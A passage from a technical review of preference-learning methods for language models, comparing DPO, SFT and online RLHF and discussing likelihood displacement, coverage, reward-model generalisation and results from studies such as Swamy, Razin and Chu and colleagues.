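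Geng and colleagues give a proof for a much simpler learner, a linear classifier trained to prefer one teacher's labels to those of a weaker teacher. On average, each update moves the student in the direction θ_c − θ_r, where θ_c and θ_r are the parameters of the better and worse teacher, scaled to equal length. Because the better teacher is closer to the true parameters, this direction points partly towards them, even if both teachers are less accurate than the student. The rest of the difference is noise from the teachers' mistakes. With many parameters, randomly drawn mistakes are almost unrelated to the student's own and do little harm if training stops in time. For example, with more than 2,000 parameters and teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time, at least 90% of teacher pairs can improve a student that is right 80% of the time.

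The weak point is the assumption that the teachers' mistakes are random. Language models learn from similar text and probably share many misconceptions, and contrasting two models can't correct a mistake they both make.

A contrast can also teach a model the wrong behaviour. Qwen 2.5 3B resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, less well than the 1.5B version (57.6 against 71.1 on average). After DPO on this pair, the Tülu model's resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7, and Geng and colleagues suspect that it learned from the difference to be less resistant. That cannot be the whole explanation, because resistance also fell, to 82.0, with the Llama pair, where the larger model was safer. It fell to 79.1 with the original Tülu 3 data, and the researchers suggest that the prompts common to all these datasets may be partly responsible.

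### How good must the chosen response be?

Pan and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. They started from the same Tülu 3 SFT model, gathered five responses to each prompt and ranked them with a reward model. On UltraFeedback prompts, when they kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one from worst to second best, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5. When they instead kept the worst response as the rejected one and improved the chosen one, the score rose from 25.8 to 36.5.

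The second comparison also widens the gap between the two responses, so Pan and colleagues ran another experiment to separate the effect of the gap from that of the chosen response's quality. When they held the gap roughly constant, raising the chosen response's reward by 2 to 3 points added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval. When they held the chosen responses constant, widening the gap by 1.6 to 3.2 points added only 0.8 to 1.4 AlpacaEval points.

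They also trained the model by SFT on the best responses alone. It scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval, close to the 37.6 from a version of DPO that drew its rejected responses from the current policy. They prove that this version of DPO approximately reduces to SFT with a mild penalty for moving away from the reference policy. As with SPIN, this is because lowering the probability of the policy's own samples has almost no net effect on average.

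Rejected responses can still help when the chosen ones are good. Standard DPO beat SFT on all five benchmarks when the rejected response was the worst one.

| Training on UltraFeedback's best responses | AlpacaEval | MMLU (knowledge) | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| SFT | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO, worst response rejected | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

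SFT on good demonstrations produced nearly all of the improvement on AlpacaEval, but none in knowledge or in following precise instructions. Those improved only when training also used the rejected responses.

Much of the apparent conflict between Pan and colleagues and Geng and colleagues comes from the range of data each study covered. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models and had GPT-4o score the responses from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the gap between chosen and rejected responses until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. Pan and colleagues may have worked mostly beyond that point, where both studies' findings suggest little benefit from a wider gap. Geng and colleagues also found that quality matters when the chosen responses are much worse than the model's own, as with Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

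The two studies disagree about how much it helps to improve chosen responses that are already better than the model's own. Geng and colleagues found little further gain, whereas Pan and colleagues found that scores kept rising as the chosen responses improved, up to the best ones. The studies graded responses on different scales, so it is hard to tell whether their good responses were equally good. Pan and colleagues' largest gains were also on AlpacaEval, which makes up only one eleventh of Geng and colleagues' average. The practical advice from the two studies is still compatible. Developers who have excellent responses should use them, and those who don't can still benefit from training on pairs of mediocre responses that clearly differ in quality.

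### Pairs in the wrong order

Both studies assume that the chosen response is usually the better one. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, checked this in five public datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 data, the reward model agreed with only 70–80% of the labels. Some of these disagreements must be the reward model's mistakes, and human judges disagree about as often. If a quarter of the pairs are in the wrong order and otherwise resemble the rest, they cancel another quarter. This halves the average difference that the model being trained learns from but doesn't change its direction, which may be why training on such noisy data works.

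Djuhera and colleagues then built a cleaner dataset, UltraMix, from all five. They kept pairs with a well-written prompt and a chosen response that the reward model scored fairly high and above the rejected one. UltraMix has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than the Tülu 3 data. A Llama 3.1 8B model averaged 50.1 on 14 benchmarks after SFT, 54.0 after DPO on the Tülu 3 data and 56.0 after DPO on UltraMix. UltraMix also gave the best results on the seven other models they tried.

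UltraMix is weaker evidence for clean labels than it first seems. The initial version, which relied on these filters alone, averaged 54.2, hardly better than the Tülu 3 data. Most of the gain came after the researchers saw where that version did badly and added 17,000 pairs, mainly on maths and programming, and then 3,000 on reasoning and information seeking. The added maths and programming pairs also had to pass the reward model's check, but the choice of tasks mattered too. The researchers adjusted the mixture using the same benchmarks they report results on, so the gain may be smaller on other tests. The filters also raised the quality of the chosen responses while removing misordered pairs, so the results don't show which matters more.

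### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. This margin can grow while both become less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected response falls by a larger factor. The lost probability then goes to responses that nobody compared. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement.

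In the feature model, one feature is enough to produce it. Suppose a model can answer "No", "Never" or "Yes", and its only feature is how negative the answer is, with a value of 2 for "Never", 1 for "No" and −1 for "Yes". Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" moves θ in the direction 1 − 2 = −1, towards less negative answers. The table shows what happens as θ falls, with β = 1.

| Change in θ | "No" (chosen) | "Never" (rejected) | "Yes" | DPO loss |
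|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 10% | 5% | 0.69 |
| −1 | 68% | 3% | 29% | 0.31 |
| −2 | 24% | 0.4% | 76% | 0.13 |

The loss keeps falling while the model shifts to the opposite answer, "Yes". This displacement arises because the answers share a parameter. It could not happen if each answer had its own score, because DPO would then raise the score of "No", lower that of "Never" and leave that of "Yes" unchanged.

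Real models also share parameters. A language model represents each token by a vector. Razin and colleagues study a simplified model trained on a single pair of one-token answers, and show that other tokens gain probability according to how well their vectors align with the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. When the two answers are similar, subtracting their vectors cancels most of what they share, and the result may point towards tokens quite different from either answer.

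They tested this by training on one prompt at a time. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Displacement was sometimes harmless. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of that probability moved to variants such as lowercase "yes".

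DPO on full responses undermined safety training in two chat models. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts from Llama 3 8B Instruct and trained the model with DPO to prefer refusals. Its refusal rate on these prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma 2B, the rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and both models showed similar drops on prompts held back from training. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so on these the model was learning to avoid one refusal in favour of a similar one.

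Probability can also shift regardless of similarity in meaning. Lowering the log-probability of one token raises the scores of all the others in proportion to their current probability, so the most likely token gains most. If four possible next tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, one large update to lower the last changes them to about 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The middle two lose probability although neither was rejected. Raising the probability of the chosen response would offset this where the two responses first differ, but after that they continue from different text, so the two updates act separately. Researchers call this shift towards the most likely token the squeezing effect, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyses it as part of a common framework for SFT, DPO and GRPO.

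*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, traces the squeezing effect to rejected responses that the model already considers unlikely. DPO's weight on such pairs often doesn't shrink enough to make them harmless. With β = 0.1, a rejected response whose probability relative to the chosen one has fallen by a factor of 22,000 still has a weight of 0.27, more than half its initial value.

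### Adding an SFT term

One remedy is to combine the two losses:

L = L_DPO − λ E [ log π(y_w|x) ]

The added term is the SFT loss on the chosen response, and λ sets its strength. If the model widens the margin by making both responses less likely, this term increases. In the example with "No" and "Never", DPO alone would continue until the model almost always answered "Yes". With λ = 1, training instead settles at 77% for "No", 4% for "Never" and 19% for "Yes". "Yes" is still almost four times as likely as before training.

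Razin and colleagues found a similar pattern in their safety experiment. An SFT term prevented the fall in refusal rates, but removing the problematic pairs raised refusal rates further. To find those pairs, they measured how similar the two responses look inside the model. Their score is

CHES = ⟨ H_w, H_l ⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

where H_w and H_l are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected response. Pairs with a high score caused the most displacement, whereas the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other predicted little. The researchers corrected the score for length and trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that refusal rates fell again. Discarding at least 85% of the data is a high price, although many of those pairs contained two refusals and were of little use for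 teaching the model to refuse.

Neither remedy is always necessary. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement there is mostly harmless. But harmful displacement may not be limited to safety. Geng and colleagues found that the Tülu model got worse when trained to prefer responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen over those from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version. Both responses became less likely during training, and the researchers suspect that the model was unlearning good behaviour, since even the rejected responses were much better than its own.

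An SFT term might well help in that case, because the chosen responses are worth imitating. With weak pairs, it could undo the benefit of the contrast. In the headings experiment, the feature model gives a DPO push of β · w · (3 − 2), which is 0.05 at the start with β = 0.1. The SFT push is λ · (3 − 5.9), so it would outweigh the preference for more headings unless λ were below about 0.017. ORPO includes the full SFT loss on every chosen response, so it looks like a poor choice for learning from weak pairs.

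## Why do a reward model and fresh samples help?

DPO and RLHF can learn from the same preference pairs, but RLHF also trains a reward model and uses it to score new samples. These steps add no information about what people prefer, because the reward model is built only from the pairs and its base model, and the new samples come from the policy itself. By the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, processing data can lose information about their source but cannot create any. One would therefore expect DPO to do at least as well as RLHF.

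In practice, online methods usually do better than offline ones. Swamy and colleagues cite comparisons by academic, industrial and open-source groups that support this, and they try to find out what the reward model and fresh samples contribute. Several of those comparisons, all from 2024, include their own explanations.

### When both routes lead to the same policy

An ordinary reward model, which Swamy and colleagues call a global reward model, gives a whole response a single score. A policy can also score a response by summing the log-probabilities it gives to the tokens, and they call this a local reward model. Their equivalence theorem, mentioned in the section on divergences, assumes that both kinds can express the same rewards and that training is exact. In the theorem's simplest version, RLHF has no reference policy and maximises reward plus entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's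 responses are.

The proof is short. Fitting a reward model and fitting a policy directly both maximise the Bradley–Terry likelihood of the same labels. If they search the same set of functions, they find the same one. Writing π̂ for the directly fitted policy, the reward model is therefore

r̂(x,y) = log π̂(y|x)

The best policy for this reward is proportional to exp(r̂), which is π̂ itself. Reinforcement learning searches the policies the network can represent for the one closest to this optimum in reverse KL, and π̂ is already among them. For instance, if a judge prefers a polite reply to a curt one 88% of the time, direct fitting makes the polite reply 88% likely. A reward model would learn a reward gap of 2 between the replies, which gives odds of e² to 1, also 88%.

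With a reference policy, the best policy is the product of the reference policy and the fitted preferences, scaled to sum to 1. The network may not be able to represent this product even if it can represent both factors. The DPO version of the theorem therefore also requires that the network can represent the product.

Neither version requires a large dataset or good coverage. But many policies may fit the labels in a small dataset equally well. In a later revision of the paper, Swamy and colleagues state explicitly that the two methods share the same set of optima. The methods can still reach different optima in that set and so produce different models.

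### An experiment with one loss

Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models on the preference data from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* to see how far practice departs from the theorem. The policy and the reward model started from the same SFT model and learned from the same pairs. Every policy was trained with the DPO loss, so differences between DPO and PPO could not affect the result. For online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the starting policy, ranked them with the reward model, and used the best and worst as a new pair. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' summaries with human-written ones. The table gives win rates (%) from three training seeds.

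| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| SFT, then offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| SFT, then offline DPO for two passes | 52.2 | – |
| SFT, then online DPO | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| SFT, then offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

When both methods started from the SFT model and took the same number of gradient steps, online DPO beat offline DPO by about 6 points at both model sizes. In the smaller model, a round of online DPO after offline DPO also helped much more than a second offline pass. To check that this did not just reflect GPT-4o's judgements, the researchers also measured the training objective itself, which combines fit to the data with closeness to the reference policy. The extra online round improved the policy on that objective too.

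Swamy and colleagues describe the training data as the only difference between the online and offline runs, but the new data differ in more than freshness. The best of 25 summaries is probably much better than the chosen response in an ordinary pair, and Pan and colleagues found that better chosen responses improve DPO. The experiment also uses a mild form of online training, since the researchers drew all the samples for a round before the round began, whereas PPO keeps sampling as the policy changes.

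### Are fresh samples valuable in themselves?

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) rejected several other explanations and concluded that on-policy samples are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete, because the labels for the new samples come from a reward model trained on the old pairs. Given that reward model, one could in principle calculate the best policy without sampling, by working backwards from every possible ending.

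This is true but of little practical use. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²³⁵ possible texts of 50 tokens. Training has to find the high-reward ones, usually by sampling. Fresh samples could therefore help the search without adding any information about human preferences.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more specific mechanism based on coverage, meaning whether the dataset includes the responses that the policy might give. The KL penalty in RLHF averages over the policy's own responses. An offline method can control only the responses in its dataset, so it needs the dataset to cover everything the policy could write. In the previous section's example, the pair contained "No" and "Never" but not "Yes", so nothing stopped DPO from making "Yes" the most likely answer. A few fresh samples would have exposed the problem.

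Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap but doubt that it explains the whole gap. In earlier studies, adding a KL penalty measured on fresh samples to DPO did not fully close it. SimPO does well on several benchmarks without a reference policy. In their own experiment, the online and offline runs used the same form of penalty.

That last argument is weaker than it looks, because Song and colleagues argue that the same penalty works better when the pairs come from the policy itself. The penalty also held each run close to the policy that generated its data, so the online round after offline DPO could move further from the SFT model. In the ideal case, two such rounds have the same effect as one round with half the β, so some of the gain from the extra online round may come from a looser penalty. This doesn't affect the comparison in which both runs start from the SFT model.

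### Easier optimisation or more data?

Another explanation is that offline training is a harder optimisation problem, with more poor solutions where training can get stuck. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued this in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, but their comparison changed both the loss and the data. Swamy and colleagues found a gap even with the same loss.

A subtler version of this idea is that redundant data can reduce the computation needed to find a solution. Filling in a few more numbers makes a Sudoku easier, even if the original numbers already determined the answer. To test this, the researchers added prompts from the SFT dataset, which nearly tripled the data for online DPO. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% in the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% in the larger one. Additional samples were therefore of little use at that point, but the first batch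 may already have provided the computational benefit.

Reward models might instead make better use of varied data. In a maze, for example, a model may be able to learn a reward just from seeing some routes that reach the exit preferred to others that don't, whereas learning a policy directly requires examples that show which way to turn at every junction. The human preference data in the main experiment came from many different models, which could have favoured the reward model.

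Swamy and colleagues therefore built a narrower dataset using only samples from the 1.4-billion-parameter SFT model, judged by GPT-4o. The win rate was 56.8% for offline DPO, 58.8% for online DPO from the SFT model, and 65.2% for online DPO after offline DPO. They take the last figure as evidence against the explanation, because a large gap remained despite the narrower data.

The 58.8% result is just as interesting, because the advantage of online DPO from the SFT model had shrunk from 6.4 points to 2. The researchers don't find this surprising, since both runs now learned from the SFT model's samples and differed mainly in whether GPT-4o or the reward model had labelled them. If that explains the change, much of the original gap came from the source of the samples, as Tang and colleagues would expect. The larger gain appeared only when the samples came from a policy that had already improved.

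### Do reward models generalise better?

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), Tajwar, Singh and colleagues recommended on-policy sampling and losses with a negative gradient, which lower the probability of some responses. They argued that online methods have an advantage when the highest-reward responses lie outside the preference data. That advantage would hold only if the reward model is accurate for those responses.

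Swamy and colleagues compared three kinds of reward model trained on the same pairs: a global one, a local one without a reference policy, and DPO's implicit reward. They measured how well each predicted held-out judgements from the same dataset. At 1.4 billion parameters, the global model had a validation likelihood of 0.593, the local one 0.567 and the DPO one 0.526. The order was the same at 2.8 billion parameters. When they used each reward model to pick the best of up to 25 new summaries, the global model again did best once there were enough samples.

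These results agree with those of Tajwar and colleagues. But the reward models started from the same SFT model, so it isn't obvious why one should predict better than another, even on familiar data.

### Judging may be simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues base their own hypothesis on the generation–verification gap. Checking a completed Sudoku takes a minute, for example, while solving one may take an hour. They suggest that judging a summary likewise requires a simpler function than writing a good one, and that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions. A limited number of preference pairs may therefore be enough to train a decent reward model but not a decent policy. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model to train a policy.

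On this view, RLHF needs to search only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches all policies. The researchers prove that, if the network can represent the best policy for every simple reward, RLHF finds the maximum-likelihood policy within this smaller set. RLHF's advantage is then statistical, because a smaller set leaves fewer ways to fit noise in the data.

This can happen even when reward models and policies are equally expressive, because a simple reward may correspond to a complicated policy. A reward model scores a response once it is complete. A policy has to choose each token according to what is likely to follow. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, write the ideal policy in terms of a value for each token:

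q(token) = β log E[ exp( r/β ) ]

The average is over the ways the reference policy might complete the response after that token, and r is the reward of the completed response. The ideal policy multiplies the reference probability of each token by exp(q/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

Suppose a polite reply to the professor has a reward of 2, a curt one has a reward of 0, and β is 1. The reference policy continues politely 90% of the time after "Dear" and 20% of the time after "Hey". The values of the two openings are log(0.9e² + 0.1) ≈ 1.91 and log(0.2e² + 0.8) ≈ 0.82. The reward model only has to recognise politeness. The policy also has to learn how strongly each opening predicts a polite reply, and similar values for every later token.

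DPO's formula links a policy to its implicit reward, but this doesn't make the two equally easy to learn. Computing the reward from the policy only requires taking logarithms, while finding the best policy for a reward requires solving a reinforcement-learning problem.

### Two attempts to remove the gap

Swamy and colleagues first checked whether judging summaries is simpler than writing them. When they used reward models to choose among summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model did almost as well as one the same size as the policy. A larger policy, however, wrote clearly better summaries. This fits the hypothesis, although noisy labels could also hide a larger reward model's advantage.

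They then designed two tasks in which judging should be about as hard as writing, so online DPO should no longer help if their hypothesis is right. In one task, the model had to summarise each post in two words, which leaves almost nothing to plan. Online DPO raised the offline DPO model's win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%.

In the other task, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written reference that the model does not see. A perfect judge would have to know what each reference says, and anyone who knew that could copy it. The offline DPO model scored 0.354. A round of online DPO left it at 0.352, while a second offline pass raised it to 0.358, so the offline model still had some room to improve.

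Both outcomes match the prediction, but they also have other possible explanations. A dataset covers two-word answers much more easily than full summaries, so Song and colleagues' account also implies a smaller gap. A reward model that cannot predict the hidden reference gives poor feedback, so fresh samples would be of little use here even if they help elsewhere.

A further check was inconclusive. If RLHF's advantage comes from needing fewer examples, it should eventually disappear as the dataset grows. Swamy and colleagues trained on increasing fractions of the preference data and found a roughly constant gap of 10 to 12 points. They suggest that even the full dataset is far too small for the gap to close. That may be true, but it means the experiment could not have produced evidence against their explanation.

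The evidence for the hypothesis therefore comes mostly from variations of one summarisation task, with small models and a single automatic judge. The researchers claim only that they found less evidence against it than against the alternatives. They expect larger gaps on tasks that require long-range planning, which would test the hypothesis more stringently.

### A model that can check but not generate

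In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenge a related explanation, that DPO's implicit reward is less accurate because the policy has to learn to generate good responses as well as recognise them. They prove that a policy can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). Any positive margin is enough to rank pairs correctly, and with δ = β = 0.1 the factor is about 2.7. A policy that initially produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts could therefore learn to rank all responses correctly and still produce a correct one fewer than three times in a billion.

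Razin and colleagues also demonstrated this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find in general. They trained Pythia-1B on pairs of valid and invalid routes. Its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model, yet the policy could not generate a single valid route.

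This doesn't refute Swamy and colleagues, whose claim is about how many examples each method needs. The theorem guarantees that a policy with the right ranking exists, but doesn't guarantee that a small dataset is enough to find it. Still, if a generation–verification gap always made the implicit reward harder to learn, we would expect the implicit reward to do worse on this task. It did not, although both models were close to 100%, which left little room for a difference.

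The experiment also suggests that sampling can help without new information, because a policy may rank responses well without being likely to write the best ones. Swamy and colleagues found that using the offline DPO model's own implicit reward to choose among its summaries improved the win rate, although a separate reward model chose better ones.

Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness of implicit rewards to their dependence on individual tokens. An ordinary reward model scores an internal representation of the whole response, so it tends to give similar scores to responses with similar meanings. The implicit reward instead depends on the probability of each token. Training a policy to begin with "Certainly" can make "Absolutely" less likely in the same position, even though the two words mean nearly the same thing there.

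In a controlled test, researchers trained ordinary and implicit reward models to prefer statements of agreement to statements of disagreement, then tested them on rewordings of both. The ordinary models still ranked every pair correctly. The implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, far below chance, so training had reversed their preferences for the new wordings.

They found a milder version of this pattern in realistic data. They trained six chat models on UltraFeedback and tested them on paraphrased and translated responses, where the ordinary reward models usually did better than the implicit rewards. On maths and programming problems, however, the implicit rewards did as well or better. A separate reward model's advantage therefore seems to lie mainly in recognising familiar content in unfamiliar words, rather than in better generalisation overall. This is useful for scoring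 fresh samples on the same kind of prompt.

### When the reward model or the policy is too limited

Shi and colleagues examine what happens when the equivalence theorem's assumptions fail. They assume unlimited pairs and exact optimisation, and ask whether each network can represent what it must learn.

| What the networks can represent | Result |
|---|---|
| The true reward and the best policy | RLHF and DPO do equally well |
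| The true reward only | RLHF does at least as well as DPO |
| The best policy only | DPO does at least as well as RLHF |
| Neither, but both are equally expressive | RLHF and DPO do equally well, and online DPO can beat both |

The accuracy of the reward model explains the second and third rows. With an accurate reward model, RLHF can find the best policy the network can represent, while DPO may produce a different one that fits the comparisons better. With a poor reward model, RLHF optimises the wrong objective, whereas DPO learns directly from the comparisons. Experiments with GPT-2 Large broadly supported this. RLHF did better than online DPO when the researchers froze half of the policy's layers, and worse when they weakened the reward model instead.

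This may help to reconcile some of the earlier results. Xu and colleagues found PPO stronger than DPO with a perfect reward signal, on safety and programming tasks. Shi and colleagues suggest that a weak reward model explains why DPO beat PPO in an experiment by Rafailov and colleagues. (A perfect reward also supplies new information with every sample, so the puzzle about information does not arise in that case.)

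They also make the argument about simple rewards more precise. In a two-token task that they constructed, the reward could depend on d features but depends on only k of them. As the number of pairs n grows, a reward model's error falls in proportion to k log(d)/n, while DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n. With 1,000 features of which 50 matter, and ignoring constant factors, the reward model's error is about a third of DPO's. DPO's error is larger because token values combine the reward with the reference policy's behaviour, so they can depend on every feature even when the reward does not.

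The faster rate requires a method designed to find a few important features, which ordinary reward-model training is not. Still, when Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 safety comparisons, the ordinary reward model increasingly outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer. This result is more direct evidence for a statistical advantage than the constant gap Swamy and colleagues observed.

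### How coverage improves during training

All of this concerns what a reward model can learn from a fixed set of pairs. In many online methods, a person or another model also judges the new samples, which adds information. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse this case in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. In each round, the current policy generates pairs, a judge labels them, and DPO updates the policy.

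Their explanation is that each update makes the next batch more informative. Suppose that good answers make up 1% of a policy's responses. In a batch of 1,000 pairs, about 20 will contain at least one good answer. If training on these pairs raises the share of good answers to 20%, about 360 pairs in the next batch will contain one. An offline learner that keeps sampling from the original policy will still get about 20 per 1,000.

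Kim and colleagues derive how many comparisons each approach needs to bring the policy within a distance ε of its target. Here C measures how poorly the starting policy covers the target, and R bounds the distance between them at the start. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the numbers are

offline: C/ε²

on-policy: the larger of R²/ε² and C · log(R/ε)

With C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, this gives a million comparisons offline and about 39,000 on-policy. Both methods need more comparisons at the start when coverage is poor, but offline learning continues to need more as it becomes more precise. The derivation assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, a simple class of policies that includes the target, and a judge whose labels follow the true preferences.

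Carefully designed data can provide some of the same benefit. Two rounds are provably enough, regardless of the starting policy's coverage, if half of each batch comes from a fixed set of prompts and responses chosen to be as informative as possible. The other half must still come from the policy.

In their experiments, a reward model labelled the samples. On Reddit summaries, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model kept improving over five rounds of on-policy DPO. When it instead made five passes over the first round's data, it stopped improving early and then got slightly worse. On general chat, Llama 3 8B Instruct started with a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 32.0%. Three passes of off-policy DPO raised it to 41.3%, while three successive on-policy rounds raised it to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4%. The advantage did not extend to tests of other abilities. Scores on MMLU were nearly identical,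 and the off-policy model did slightly better on TruthfulQA.

In the summarisation experiment, the same reward model labelled the data for both runs, but only one run kept improving. A simpler reward function cannot explain that difference, so fresh samples must have had some value of their own. The on-policy run received new labels in every round, but only from that fixed reward model. If the reward model is mistaken, on-policy training will lead the policy towards the reward model's mistakes more efficiently. Kim and colleagues' theory explains how sampling helps a policy learn what a judge prefers, but the quality of the judge is a separate problem.

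### Which arguments apply to SFT?

A similar puzzle about information arises in SFT, since a model's own samples contain nothing new about the expert. In the case covered by the theorem on SPIN, adding these samples makes no difference on average.

The argument about simple rewards also applies to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ng and Russell made it for IRL in 2000, long before anyone applied it to preference data. If training favours simple rewards, IRL searches only among policies that are optimal for one of them, whereas SFT has to learn the right next token in every context. Swamy and colleagues cite IRL's successes as further support for their hypothesis, but their own experiments used only preference data.

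The other explanations mostly concern the choice between online and offline preference methods. SFT has no KL penalty that could fail outside the dataset, and nobody uses its implicit reward to rank responses. Tajwar and colleagues recommend a negative gradient, which distinguishes DPO from SFT, and on-policy sampling, which distinguishes online methods from both DPO and SFT.

In Swamy and colleagues' main experiment with the 1.4-billion-parameter model, offline DPO improved on SFT by 23.5 points, and online DPO from the same starting point added another 6.4. Most of the improvement over SFT therefore required neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples. Part of the 23.5-point gain may again reflect the difference in standards between Reddit users and paid labellers.

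## How do generalisation, forgetting, diversity and truthfulness differ?

Most of the win rates so far measure how well a model answers prompts like those it was trained on. Developers also care whether the model handles unfamiliar prompts, whether it keeps its earlier abilities, how much its answers vary, and whether what it writes is true. Models trained with SFT and preference optimisation can differ on each of these even when judges rate their answers to everyday prompts equally.

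### Unfamiliar prompts

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of SFT and RLHF on unfamiliar prompts in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with PPO against a learned reward model, and tested both versions on Reddit posts and news articles. They also tested existing SFT and RLHF instruction-following models on AlpacaEval and on a harder set of instructions with several linked steps. GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer.

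The RLHF models did better than the SFT models on every test. But a model that leads on familiar prompts will often lead on new ones too, so Kirk and colleagues also measured how far each model's win rate dropped between the two. The drop was about the same for both methods on news articles and AlpacaEval, but much smaller for RLHF on the multi-step instructions. In direct comparisons, RLHF's win rate over SFT rose by about 3.5 points from familiar prompts to AlpacaEval. The researchers call the results mixed once they control for performance on familiar prompts.

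They also tried best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model. Its win rate dropped as much on news articles as the SFT model's did. The reward model's accuracy fell only from 75.8% on Reddit posts to 71.6% on news, where human judges also agree with one another less. The reward model apparently generalised well to news, unlike the SFT model's writing, which fits the idea that judging a summary is simpler than writing one.

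On 25 news articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT summary only 8% of the time, whereas human labellers preferred each of them to the reference 30% of the time. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but RLHF's advantage on news seems to depend largely on using GPT-4 as the judge.

### When the rules change

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger difference on tasks where a program checks the answer. In one, the model sees four playing cards and has to write an equation that uses each card once and equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. In the other task, the model navigates city streets. It learned to give compass directions such as "northeast", but the test required relative ones such as "slightly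 left".

The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on demonstrations, then continued training from that checkpoint with either PPO or more SFT, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows success rates or accuracy (%) under the changed conditions.

| Task and change | Shared starting point | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new rule | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
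| Cards as images, new rule | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Navigation in text, new directions | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation with images, new directions | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

The training data helps explain the fall from 80.8% to 1.3%. Every demonstration used compass directions, so a model that always answers with one fits the data perfectly, whatever the prompt asks for. Yet RL training also used only one rule, and it raised accuracy under the other.

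RL also had help that SFT lacked, because the checking program returned a message when an answer was wrong and the model could try again. On the text version of the card game, RL with one check improved accuracy under the new rule by only 0.48 points, whereas RL with ten checks improved it by 5.99. RL needed SFT to get started. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the base model, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling responses from which the program could not extract an answer.

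In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) challenged the idea that SFT simply memorises. They repeated the text version of the card game with two models and measured accuracy under the new rule throughout training, instead of only at the end.

| Stage | Llama 3.2 11B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Best point, early in SFT | 17.5 | 19.7 |
| End of SFT | 9.0 | 17.1 |
| After RL | 15.4 | 19.7 |

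SFT at first improved performance on the new rule but later reduced it. RL then recovered nearly all of the loss in Qwen and about three quarters of it in Llama, but neither model did better than its best SFT checkpoint. Jin and colleagues conclude that RL mostly restores what excessive SFT has damaged. Like Chu and colleagues, they found that RL could not restore a model's performance after SFT had gone on for too long.

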